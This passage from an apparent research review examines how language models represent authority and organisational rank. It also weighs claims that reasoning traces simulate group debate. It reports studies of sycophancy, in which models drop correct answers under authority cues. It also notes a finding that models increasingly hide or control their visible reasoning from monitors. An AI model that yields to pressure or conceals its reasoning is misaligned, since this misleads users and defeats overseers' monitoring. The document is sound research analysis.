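The closest published work to a search for rank is about how much authority a text gives to a claim. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied what a model does when its prompt contradicts what it learned in training. In one prompt, the grass is "definitely purple", and in another, there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. Both prompts end with a question about its colour. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim in 90 per cent of high-authority prompts and 14 per cent of low-authority prompts.

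Shih and colleagues found a direction for authority by subtracting the mean activation for low-authority prompts from the mean for high-authority ones. All of these prompts made true claims, such as that the grass is green, so the direction could not simply be a signal of conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. They then tested the direction on false claims. Adding four times the direction to the activations for low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 14 to 76 per cent. Subtracting three times the direction from the activations for high-authority prompts lowered it from 90 to 6 per cent. A random vector of equal length had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction also favoured the colour the prompt had named, which gained more than the eleven others in 76 per cent of cases.

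A push of that size shows that the direction can control the answer, but an unedited model might still make little use of it. Shih and colleagues therefore also swapped naturally occurring values between matched prompts. With s as the direction scaled to length 1 and z = s · h as an activation's position along it, a low-authority prompt receives the value from its high-authority twin:

h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low)s

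They made the opposite swap in the high-authority prompt, and repeated both swaps at eight layers. The swaps closed 68 per cent of the gap between the two conditions in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Swaps along random directions closed almost none of it.

These percentages add up the changes in both prompts, so the score would have been 200 per cent if each prompt had fully taken on its twin's behaviour. On average, a swap moved a prompt about a third of the way towards its twin's behaviour in Qwen and about 15 per cent of the way in OLMo. Much of the effect of authority must therefore pass through something other than this direction. When Shih and colleagues added a second direction, the effect roughly doubled, but second directions computed from shuffled authority labels worked at least as well in all 99 attempts. Those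 directions could change the answer without having anything specific to do with authority.

The original direction worked across several kinds of cue, including cited evidence and source credibility, but it did not carry over well to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from colours closed 9 per cent of the gap, compared with 57 per cent for a direction learned from materials. With facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one subject separated high from low authority on the other almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.995), but swaps along it barely affected the answers. That experiment changed only one layer at a time, which is a weaker intervention than the swaps at eight layers.

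Authority in this sense is very different from rank in an organisation. "Definitely" and "unverified rumor" indicate how reliable a claim is, and a model that trusts a firm statement over a rumour is responding to evidence. Rank is a relation between people, so Anna can be senior to Ben and junior to Carla. Rank also concerns what people may decide. Ben may have to carry out Anna's instruction even if he is sure she has the facts wrong, and a direction that means "believe this" would not capture that obligation.

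*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* studies something closer to rank. Its prompts included a hint that attributed the same wrong answer to a medical question to people at four career stages, from first-year student to board-certified physician. The more senior the person, the more often three models abandoned an answer they had got right. For each question, the researchers took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the model's activations on the same question without a hint switched 63 to 82 per cent of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference across all questions worked no better than adding a random vector.

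The paper concludes that the authority signal depends on the content of each question. However, each difference also contains the hinted letter. Adding the difference may just push the model towards that letter, an effect that would cancel out in an average over questions with different hinted letters. The experiment therefore does not establish whether these models have a general direction for medical rank.

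### Roles, parties and trees

No published study has probed a language model for the structure of a whole organisation. The closest studies examine individual roles, political positions and abstract hierarchies.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped the characters that three models can play. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, with five prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles close to the default assistant, such as evaluators and consultants. In Qwen and Llama, the next direction ran from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers and amateurs.

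None of the leading directions looked like rank. This is only weak evidence that models lack such a direction, because the analysis picks out the largest differences among the roles on the list. A leviathan probably differs from a consultant far more than a consultant differs from her manager. The swarm role, which talks as "we", also isn't much like a firm with departments. The directions seem to come from pretraining, which is useful to know when studying organisations. When Lu and colleagues ran the same responses through the base version of Google's Gemma 2, they found nearly identical directions.

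There is more evidence on politics. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on Llama's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a probe distinguished Republicans from Democrats with an AUC of about 0.94, compared with 0.715 for the difference of means. The probe might have learned topics or the habits of particular politicians, so the strictest test is on members whose tweets were left out of its training data.

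Tam also steered the model along the probe's direction on 150 prompts. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the complaint to a real congressman who had apparently never said it. Other completions went against the push, including an argument against repealing Obamacare when the model was pushed right and an invented warning from Barack Obama against expanding the Supreme Court when it was pushed left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the political views that models expressed in several languages by changing the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Party membership is a kind of social position, but neither party ranks above the other.

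*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* studied hierarchies of categories, including organisations sorted by type. From a model's activations, its method picked the right parent category for 90 to 98 per cent of organisations, and edits to the activations switched the model to a chosen new category 46 to 75 per cent of the time. These hierarchies record that a bank is a kind of company, for example, but not who reports to whom inside the bank.

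Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, offer the most suitable method for an organisation chart, which is usually a tree. They gave models small trees of numbered points and asked for the shortest path between two of them. Their probes recovered each point's depth in the tree and the number of steps between any two points. Deleting the directions the probes had found greatly reduced the model's accuracy. A probe trained on shallow trees still measured distances well in deeper ones, but its depth estimates had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 with the true depths. These prompts spelled out the tree, which office documents rarely do. In maths problems, where the hierarchy of steps was only implicit, the correlation between estimated and true distances was at most 0.29.

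An older study by Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) made the broader claim in its title, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*. They used 20,000 common words and Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. They fitted a mapping from a model's word vectors to vectors computed from Wikidata on 16,000 of the words, then tested it on the other 4,000. With the best model, the right word was among the 50 nearest candidates more than 60 per cent of the time, against about 1 per cent by chance. Larger models generally did better.

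Christiansen and colleagues describe databases like Wikidata as models of "collective, institutional knowledge", meaning facts that a community has agreed on and written down. Two maps of single words can match because Paris is near France in both, but such a match doesn't show how an institution distributes authority.

### Forty fictional firms

The missing study could use invented firms, so that the researchers know every reporting line and the firms cannot appear in the model's training data. The numbers below are illustrative.

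Each of 40 firms has twelve employees: a head, three section leaders who report to the head, and eight staff who report to the section leaders. Every firm uses the same twelve job titles, such as "finance lead" and "compliance lead", but a random draw assigns them to positions, so the finance lead heads one firm and is among the eight staff in another. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) also used invented organisations, one flat and one with several levels, but it was about controlling who may see what.

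Each firm has about thirty short documents, including emails, minutes and handover notes. None contains an organisation chart or says outright who is in charge. The reader has to infer this from events, such as Dana approving Lewis's leave or Lewis asking Dana to sign off a purchase. A model from a different developer writes the documents in two versions. In one, people write to their superiors as they normally would. In the other, everyone is equally polite, so the reader can't infer rank from tone.

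At the end of the file comes a list of the employees in random order. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at each name on this list can draw on all the documents. The researchers record them and train a probe on 30 firms:

P(A is above B) = σ(w · (h_A − h_B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This probe gives everybody a place on a single ladder. It cannot represent the fact that a section leader commands her own staff and nobody else's, so a second probe, adapted from Dawes and colleagues, estimates distances on the chart:

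‖M(h_A − h_B)‖ ≈ number of reporting steps between A and B

The matrix M reduces the activations to a few dimensions. The researchers then test both probes on the other 10 firms. Each firm has 19 pairs in which one person is directly or indirectly above the other, so the first probe has 190 test pairs.

The probe has to outperform simpler methods. One is a word-count baseline that uses each person's job title and the number of times each word appears in their messages. This baseline may do quite well, since function words alone reveal a lot about power. Another comparison is the same probe trained with employees' positions shuffled within each training firm.

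| Method | Pairs ordered correctly in 10 new firms (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Job titles alone | 50% |
| Word counts | 68% |
| Probe trained on shuffled positions | 51% |
| Probe trained on real positions | 81% |

The key result is the probe's 13-point lead over word counts. Pairs from one firm share documents, so the researchers should calculate the lead separately for each firm. If those ten figures have a standard deviation of 9 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 7 to 19 points. The lead should remain, and preferably grow, in the equally polite version.

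To test whether the model also uses this information, the researchers have it write an email from Lewis, who has discovered that the firm paid a supplier twice, and fill in the recipient. Lewis and Omar both report to Dana, and the unedited model sends the email to Dana 84 per cent of the time and to Omar 5 per cent. The researchers then compute a steering direction by averaging h_superior − h_subordinate over the training pairs, and swap Dana's and Omar's values along it wherever their names appear. Suppose Omar now receives 45 per cent of the emails, but only 6 per cent after a swap along a random direction and 8 per cent after a swap along a direction computed from shuffled positions. That would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of rank to choose the recipient.

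Two checks guard against other interpretations. First, the swap should not change the model's answers to unrelated questions, such as which of the two keeps the supplier's file. Second, the researchers should raise Lewis's own value until he appears to run the section. If the direction represents rank, he should report the problem less often and deal with it himself more often. If he reports it more often, the direction probably has to do with urgency or caution.

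Success would show that a model can build an organisation chart from documents and act on it. The charts would come from the prompt, so the most the model could have inherited from pretraining is the general idea of rank that it applies to them. Testing the same direction on a hospital ward or a regiment would show how general that idea is. Researchers would need base models, or models trained on chosen texts, to find out where the idea came from.

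### How such a study can mislead

Job titles are the most obvious giveaway, since a probe could just detect the word "director". The random draw removes this clue, and the first row of the table gives a check that it worked. Other clues, such as how often someone is mentioned, are easier to miss. People mention and copy in their bosses more often than their juniors, so a probe might rely on the number of mentions. The documents should mention everyone about equally often, or the word-count baseline should also include the number of mentions.

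A powerful probe can also solve the problem by itself. Given the activations for every token, a large network could find the leave approvals and reconstruct the chart, much as a human reader would. It would then score well even if the model had never worked out who was in charge. A linear probe that sees only the names on the final list is far less able to do this. Researchers can also check for this by applying the same probe to the model's earliest layer and to an untrained copy with random weights. If it does equally well there, the probe, rather than the model, is working out the structure. Dawes and colleagues limited their probes to the ten main directions of variation. With more directions, the probes became more accurate, but deleting the directions they found harmed the model's performance less.

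A probe can also read something that is only correlated with its target. In the medical study, a probe that had learned to identify the correct answer failed badly after the physician's wrong hint, and the paper concludes that the hint erased the model's knowledge. But the probe may have learned to read the answer the model was about to give. The model had originally answered these questions correctly, so the two answers were the same, and a probe reading the model's upcoming answer would fail in the same way after the hint. The firms need cases that separate the target from what correlates with it, such as an email that should go to a colleague who is not the writer's superior.

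A more surprising trap is that a good probe can be a poor tool for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a probe and the difference of means:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d

The formula is close to that of the best linear probe when λ is small and approaches the difference of means as λ grows. The directions were compared at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for reading the concept was not the best for changing it. Directions closer to the difference of means worked better for steering.

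In the two-number example, the probe largely ignores the second number because it is noisy, but later layers may respond to both. Pushing along the probe's direction then leaves out much of what normally changes with seniority. How much this matters depends on the property. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it did about as well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, adds that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

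So a researcher who steers with the probe and sees no change in Lewis's emails cannot conclude that the model does not use rank. The design therefore uses one direction to read rank and another to change it. The same problem may also help explain Tam's uneven results, since she steered along her probe's direction. Even with the better direction, a failed swap would be ambiguous, because the model can still attend to the earlier email in which Dana approved the leave.

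### How far researchers trust these tools

In late 2026, interpretability researchers disagree about whether they need sparse autoencoders. These tools became popular because single neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and can understand most neurons directly.

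*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons add two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. A search for rank has labelled examples, so a probe is probably better for detecting it.

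*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that few neurons matter for any one token. Others are unconvinced. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

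Two of the largest research teams have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to specific problems on which it can measure progress. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. The team already uses tools that read activations to monitor models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

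The study of fictional firms fits this narrower approach. It does not require a complete account of how a model works, and the researchers can check every prediction against a chart they drew themselves.

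## Testing whether one model reasons like a group

Some researchers argue that a single model can do more than work out an organisation chart from emails. They think it can reason like a group, because it has learned how people argue and uses this to solve problems. Their evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before answering. This working, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a conversation, with questions, answers, objections and changes of plan. The words "wait" and "but" appear very often.

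Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that reasoning models owe part of their accuracy to a simulated debate among perspectives with different personalities and expertise. They decline to say whether a reasoning trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such a discussion. Experiments can still test the narrower claim that conversation helps a model to reason.

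### Counting the signs of conversation

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following. They mainly compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. Each pair shares a base model, but R1 and QwQ are reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The non-reasoning models wrote out their working because they were prompted to.

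An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them. It also applied Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for observing small groups, which sorts utterances into twelve kinds. Six are about the task (asking for or giving information, opinions and suggestions), three are negative (disagreement, tension and antagonism), and three are positive (agreement, relief of tension and solidarity). Kim and colleagues call these "roles", but they differ from positions like chair or treasurer because anyone in a meeting can switch between these kinds of utterance within a minute.

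The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that show each behaviour, adjusted for the problem and trace length.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with V3 | QwQ compared with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (p = .127) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking (Bales) | +18.9 | +20.0 |
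| Giving (Bales) | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Negative (Bales) | +16.2 | +45.0 |
| Positive (Bales) | +27.8 | +31.2 |

Most of these differences are large, and model size does not explain them, since the behaviours were uncommon in all four ordinary models, which ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. But R1 showed no significant increase in conflict, the behaviour most characteristic of a debate. This result appears only in a supplementary table, while R1's other three results are in the article's main text. R1 did score higher on Bales's negative categories, which include disagreement, so the two measures of dissent gave different results.

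Agreement between the judge and a human rater averaged 0.76 across the eight measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest, at 0.63, for question-answering, the behaviour with the biggest difference between R1 and V3. These figures come from only 80 traces.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much these behaviours contribute to the reasoning models' accuracy. They attribute 7 points of the models' 26-point advantage to social behaviour directly and 1 point to its effect on habits such as checking and backtracking. Another 6 points have no measured cause. These parts add up to 14 points, not 26. This kind of analysis also cannot establish causation.

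### How a judge codes a trace

In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven perspectives in its trace. Three turns begin as follows, with some of the judge's codes for each whole turn:

| Words in the trace | Conversational behaviours | Bales's categories |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, that's not a word. Let me correct: 'blaze' or 'flames'." | 1 question and answer, 2 shifts, 1 conflict | 2 suggestions, 2 opinions, 1 disagreement |
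| "But note: 'cast' can be less forceful than 'flung'. So let's use 'hurled'." | 1 shift, 1 conflict | 1 suggestion, 1 opinion |
| "Final decision: 'I hurled my hatred into the flames.'" | 1 reconciliation | 1 opinion, 1 antagonism |

People have thoughts like these when they revise a sentence alone. The antagonism in the last row is odd because nobody is under attack. The judge may have been influenced by the word "hatred".

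The judge's instructions partly determine the result. They give "Wait, that can't be right..." as an example of conflict, and they list "but", "however", "wait" and a switch from calculating to checking as possible signs of a new perspective. The judge could therefore count as two people a single writer who adds up a column, notices a mistake and corrects it. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a detailed review on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the published charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4.

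Kim and colleagues tested how well the judge counts voices on 1,196 transcripts of public debates, with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number, and it assigned 82 per cent of words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge finds several voices in one person's words, which is the error that matters most here. Diaries, or recordings of people solving puzzles aloud on their own, could be used to measure it.

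The published coding of the rewriting task also contains one long passage twice, first split among several voices and then as a single turn by one voice, with five conflicts in it. This is probably a matching error, because the method finds each turn by its first ten words and two sentences in this trace begin with the same ten. The error would not affect the table of differences, which uses counts from whole traces, but it is a reason for caution about which voice each passage is assigned to.

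### Turning up a signal of surprise

To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1. They used one of the 32,768 components of a sparse autoencoder, chosen because it responds to words such as "Oh!" and seems to mark surprise or realisation. About 66 per cent of the passages that activated it were conversational. The model's task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

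Without steering, the model solved 27.1 per cent of 1,024 puzzles. Strengthening the component raised the share solved to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered the share to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening it also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent. The model checked its work more often too, comparing a result with the target about six more times per trace.

As a control, Kim and colleagues steered the model with 300 random conversational components and 300 random non-conversational ones. The conversational ones improved accuracy by 4.2 points more than the non-conversational ones. The chosen component improved accuracy by 27.7 points, so most of its effect seems to come from something more specific than conversation.

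The steered model may do better because it keeps trying. In the sample traces, the unsteered model writes one short paragraph, uses numbers that the puzzle did not supply, and stops. The steered model tries one combination after another until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Persistence helps in Countdown because a solver can check every attempt with simple arithmetic. The accuracy figures do not adjust for the length of the search. A person working alone also solves more puzzles by trying more combinations. The LessWrong review adds that one unknown process inside the model might produce both the conversational wording and the better reasoning.

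Steering also activated several hundred more components that an LLM judge had classed as related to personality or expertise, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence of more diverse perspectives. But the labels are doubtful, because the personality and expertise lists describe some components differently. Component 26139 is "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" on the personality list and mathematical concepts about integers on the expertise list. Component 14476 is emotional themes in stories on one list and quantities and units on the other. The mathematical descriptions are much more plausible in an arithmetic puzzle, so some of the additional components counted as personality-related may relate to arithmetic instead.

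### Rewarding only correct answers

The other causal test used reinforcement learning on Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model. The reward for each attempt at a Countdown puzzle was:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

Training rewarded accuracy and format, each scored 0 or 1, but not conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and question-answering and conflict became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

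At step 120, the judge found two voices in a sample trace, one trying combinations and the other remarking that none had worked. Kim and colleagues point to the trace's use of "we" as a sign that the voices recognise themselves as a collective. But mathematicians write "we" in single-author papers, and the study's sample of monologue also contains "we need to" and "we can".

Before reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues trained some copies of the model on 500 dialogues among two to four characters, and others on monologues that solved the same problems. At step 40, the dialogue group solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the monologue group 28 per cent. A copy given neither kind of training solved about 6 per cent, according to the LessWrong review. With Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue group solved 11 per cent at step 70 and the monologue group 5 per cent. At step 150, the figures were 40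 and 18 per cent.

It is less clear whether the advantage lasts. The main text says that dialogue leads to higher final accuracy, but a figure caption says that both groups eventually converge. According to the review, the charts show convergence for Qwen but not for Llama. The abstract of *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, mentions the advantage over base models but not the comparison with monologue, perhaps just to save space.

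According to the review, this experiment is the strongest evidence in the study, and only the format differed between the two groups. I think that is an overstatement.

The samples also differ in content. In one dialogue, a speaker rejects the numbers 2 and 7, wrongly claiming that they share a factor, and the other speaker corrects the mistake. The monologue for the same problem contains no mistake. The instructions for generating dialogues also mentioned that disagreement can help, while those for monologues specified only step-by-step reasoning. The dialogue group may therefore have learned to notice and correct errors, which a single writer can also do.

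In the Llama version, Kim and colleagues merged the characters' contributions into a single block of reasoning, and the advantage over monologue was larger than with Qwen. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that clearly separated speakers are not essential.

Kim and colleagues also found that training on Countdown dialogues helped models learn to spot political misinformation faster. That comparison had no monologue group, so any practice at reasoning might have helped as much.

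### A debate or one writer's second thoughts

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about the same "wait". They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and searched more than a million traces for places where a model switched strategies partway through. These shifts occurred in about 6.3 per cent of traces, did not become more frequent with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. They interpret the shifts as a symptom of instability rather than insight.

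Telling an uncertain model to reconsider, however, raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 8.4 points. This fits the steering result, because in both cases an outside intervention made the model reconsider, and neither experiment needed a second party. The study does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, since its models were much smaller than R1 and it counted only real changes of strategy. Models may also change strategy most often on problems they would have got wrong anyway.

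*First Try Matters* (2025) separates reflections that correct a wrong answer from those that confirm the existing one. Across eight models, it found that the first candidate answer largely determined success. It also found more reflection on easier sets of problems, whereas Kim and colleagues report more conversation on harder ones, though with exceptions. Their judge rated logical deduction puzzles the easiest, yet these produced 3.1 conflicts per trace, about as many as hard probability problems did.

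One team describes QwQ-32B's reasoning as a society, but *DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a monologue with too little diversity and treats its repeated "Wait..." as a sign of poor focus. When Shu and colleagues put ten problems from a mathematics competition into one prompt, the model's accuracy fell from 74 to 27 per cent. It wrote about as much as it did for a single problem, so it may simply have done too little working on each one. Shu and colleagues then trained models to write explicit dialogues, and these models did better on the more complex combinations of problems. The two teams describe the same model's traces in opposite ways, so the label "dialogue" cannot yet be treated as a measurement.

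The LessWrong review lists three explanations that fit all of Kim and colleagues' results. The model may have learned that certain phrases are useful. It may internally represent several reasoners that exchange ideas, which is the only one of the three explanations that would make it anything like a group. Or it may combine competing hypotheses in some other way and produce text that happens to resemble conversation.

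### Conversation and institution

Suppose the second reading is right. An institution has more structure than a conversation. A court, for example, has roles that outlast the people who fill them, rules that settle who may speak, and rulings that bind even people who think them mistaken. Two strangers arguing about a train timetable have none of these. The difference matters for proposals to govern AI through institutions, because a habit of arguing doesn't give anyone the authority to decide.

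There is little evidence of lasting roles. The judge described the voices separately for each trace, so the "critical verifier" in a chemistry problem may not be the same character as the fidelity checker in the rewriting task. The LessWrong review lists as an open question whether particular perspectives recur. The judge also used each sentence's function to decide which voice it belonged to, so a voice made up of all the checking sentences will look like a consistent checker in any text.

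Authority is even harder to find. In the rewriting trace, one voice announces a "final choice" and later a "final decision", but other voices reopen the matter both times. The study also does not test for deference, which would require a claim to carry more weight because of the voice it comes from.

Nothing in the study would pass Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the pressure came from a program that scored answers, not from the voices' reactions to one another. If checking one's work is simply the best way to solve Countdown, every run should arrive at it, and it would be a good technique rather than a convention.

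### Models that do not show their working

All of these studies depend on traces that people can read. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The absence of debate in a trace is therefore no evidence that a model lacks group structure. Even when a trace contains a lively debate, it may only reflect the model's writing style.

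With open models, researchers can at least test whether the conversational wording of a reasoning trace affects accuracy. They could stop the trace halfway, rewrite it as a plain monologue with the same steps and mistakes, and let the model finish. If accuracy stays the same, the conversational wording did not contribute to it. For a model that writes no trace, they would have to look for the voices in its activations. Finding separate patterns for proposing and checking would not be enough to show that the model reasons like a group, because one person can do both.

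### Results that would separate a group from a careful writer

The training experiment needs two more groups. All four should see the same problems, in texts of equal length:

| Training text | If separate speakers matter | If self-correction matters |
|---|---|---|
| One writer, no mistakes | Slow learning | Slow learning |
| One writer who corrects mistakes | Slow learning | Fast learning |
| Several speakers, no mistakes | Fast learning | Slow learning |
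| Several speakers who correct one another | Fast learning | Fast learning |

Judging from their samples, Kim and colleagues seem to have compared something close to the first row with the last, which cannot distinguish the two explanations. Another version could keep the dialogues but shuffle the speakers' labels from line to line. If models learn as fast from the shuffled dialogues as from the originals, consistent characters do not speed up learning.

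Groups also do well partly because their members make different mistakes. James Evans, one of Kim's co-authors, told VentureBeat that a debate needs "different views and dispositions", not just the format. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always make the same errors, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested whether a model's second attempt repeats the type of failure in its first. Researchers could likewise test whether the voices in a trace repeat each other's types of failure, using separate runs of the same model as the benchmark. If the voices share more errors than the separate runs do, the supposed society is less diverse than a set of repeated runs.

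Even independent errors would show only that the voices offer a useful variety of views. To test for authority, researchers could insert the same wrong intermediate result into a half-finished trace, attributing it either to the voice that usually makes the final decision or to another voice. Both voices should have been right equally often up to that point, and the wording should be equally confident. A model that only checks its work in varied ways should accept the error about equally often in both cases. If it accepts the error more often from the deciding voice, and the difference follows that role when the voices swap roles, then a voice's standing affects the reasoning in the trace independently of the evidence.

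## Tracing a pattern to training data or to later training

A pattern in a model's behaviour can come from its pretraining text, from post-training or from the prompt, and people often attribute it to one of these without testing. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions in which a model played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds, saying only that it still did not meet the rubric. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and whether poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". Each agent then filled in a survey of political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

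After the repeated rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all became more critical of the system. The largest shift was towards agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small, at 2 to 5 per cent. Sonnet's was 0.6 standard deviations, which sounds larger because its answers varied little between sessions. Only Sonnet also became more favourable to unions and redistribution. Pay and politeness made little difference. In a small follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read a note from a session of grinding work gave more critical answers even after light work, although the notes rarely mentioned politics.

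Imas and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing about work to play the sort of person who does such jobs. A *Fortune* article by Lichtenberg (2026), *AI seems to turn Marxist after overwork, top researchers find*, suggests the anti-capitalist side of the online forum Reddit as a possible reason. The experiment did not vary the training data, so it tested neither idea. It also did not rule out the prompt as the cause. Grinding sessions had more rounds than light ones, so a version with five or six rounds of useful feedback is needed to separate the effect of the feedback from that of the number of rounds. Some agents' writing also suggested that they recognised they were in a study.

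### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

The method that takes the least compute is to give the same text to a base model and its post-trained version. It requires no training, but the developer must have released both models.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of models on seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. They counted how often a model that knew the right answer switched to the wrong one the cue suggested. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model's count was 1 to 4 per cent of the post-trained model's.

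These counts may exaggerate the contrast, because a base model that gets fewer questions right has fewer right answers to abandon. For OLMo-2, the counts differ by a factor of about 25, but the rates the study reports differ by a factor of about 11. Before post-training, the model gave way on 5.3 per cent of the questions it could answer correctly, compared with 57.7 per cent after the first stage.

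A base model might also encode a cue that doesn't affect its answers. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a probe on the base model's activations to distinguish the prompts on which the post-trained model had given way to the cue from those on which it had resisted. They also ran the probe on the questions without the cue, because the model might have given way on questions that were simply harder. In the same four families, the cue improved the probe's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The exception was the user's suggested answer, the cue most like social pressure, which improved it by 0.17.

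In Qwen 2.5, by contrast, the base model yielded more often than the post-trained one. Its developers had used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, which may explain this. A base model can therefore reflect the influence of post-training as well as what people write.

Activations can also show what a base model has learned but does not express in its output. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models from seven families already represent five kinds of moral concern, and that post-training altered these representations rather than creating them. Authority, which covers respect for rank and tradition, was the most strongly encoded of the five.

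A variation on this method swaps the post-training data between base models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) trained OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three random seeds each, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, both weak fits. The two base models also differ in architecture, so the result cannot be attributed to their pretraining text alone, although the same pattern appeared with Llama 2 and Mistral.

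### Following a model through its checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. If they publish them, researchers can see when a habit appears.

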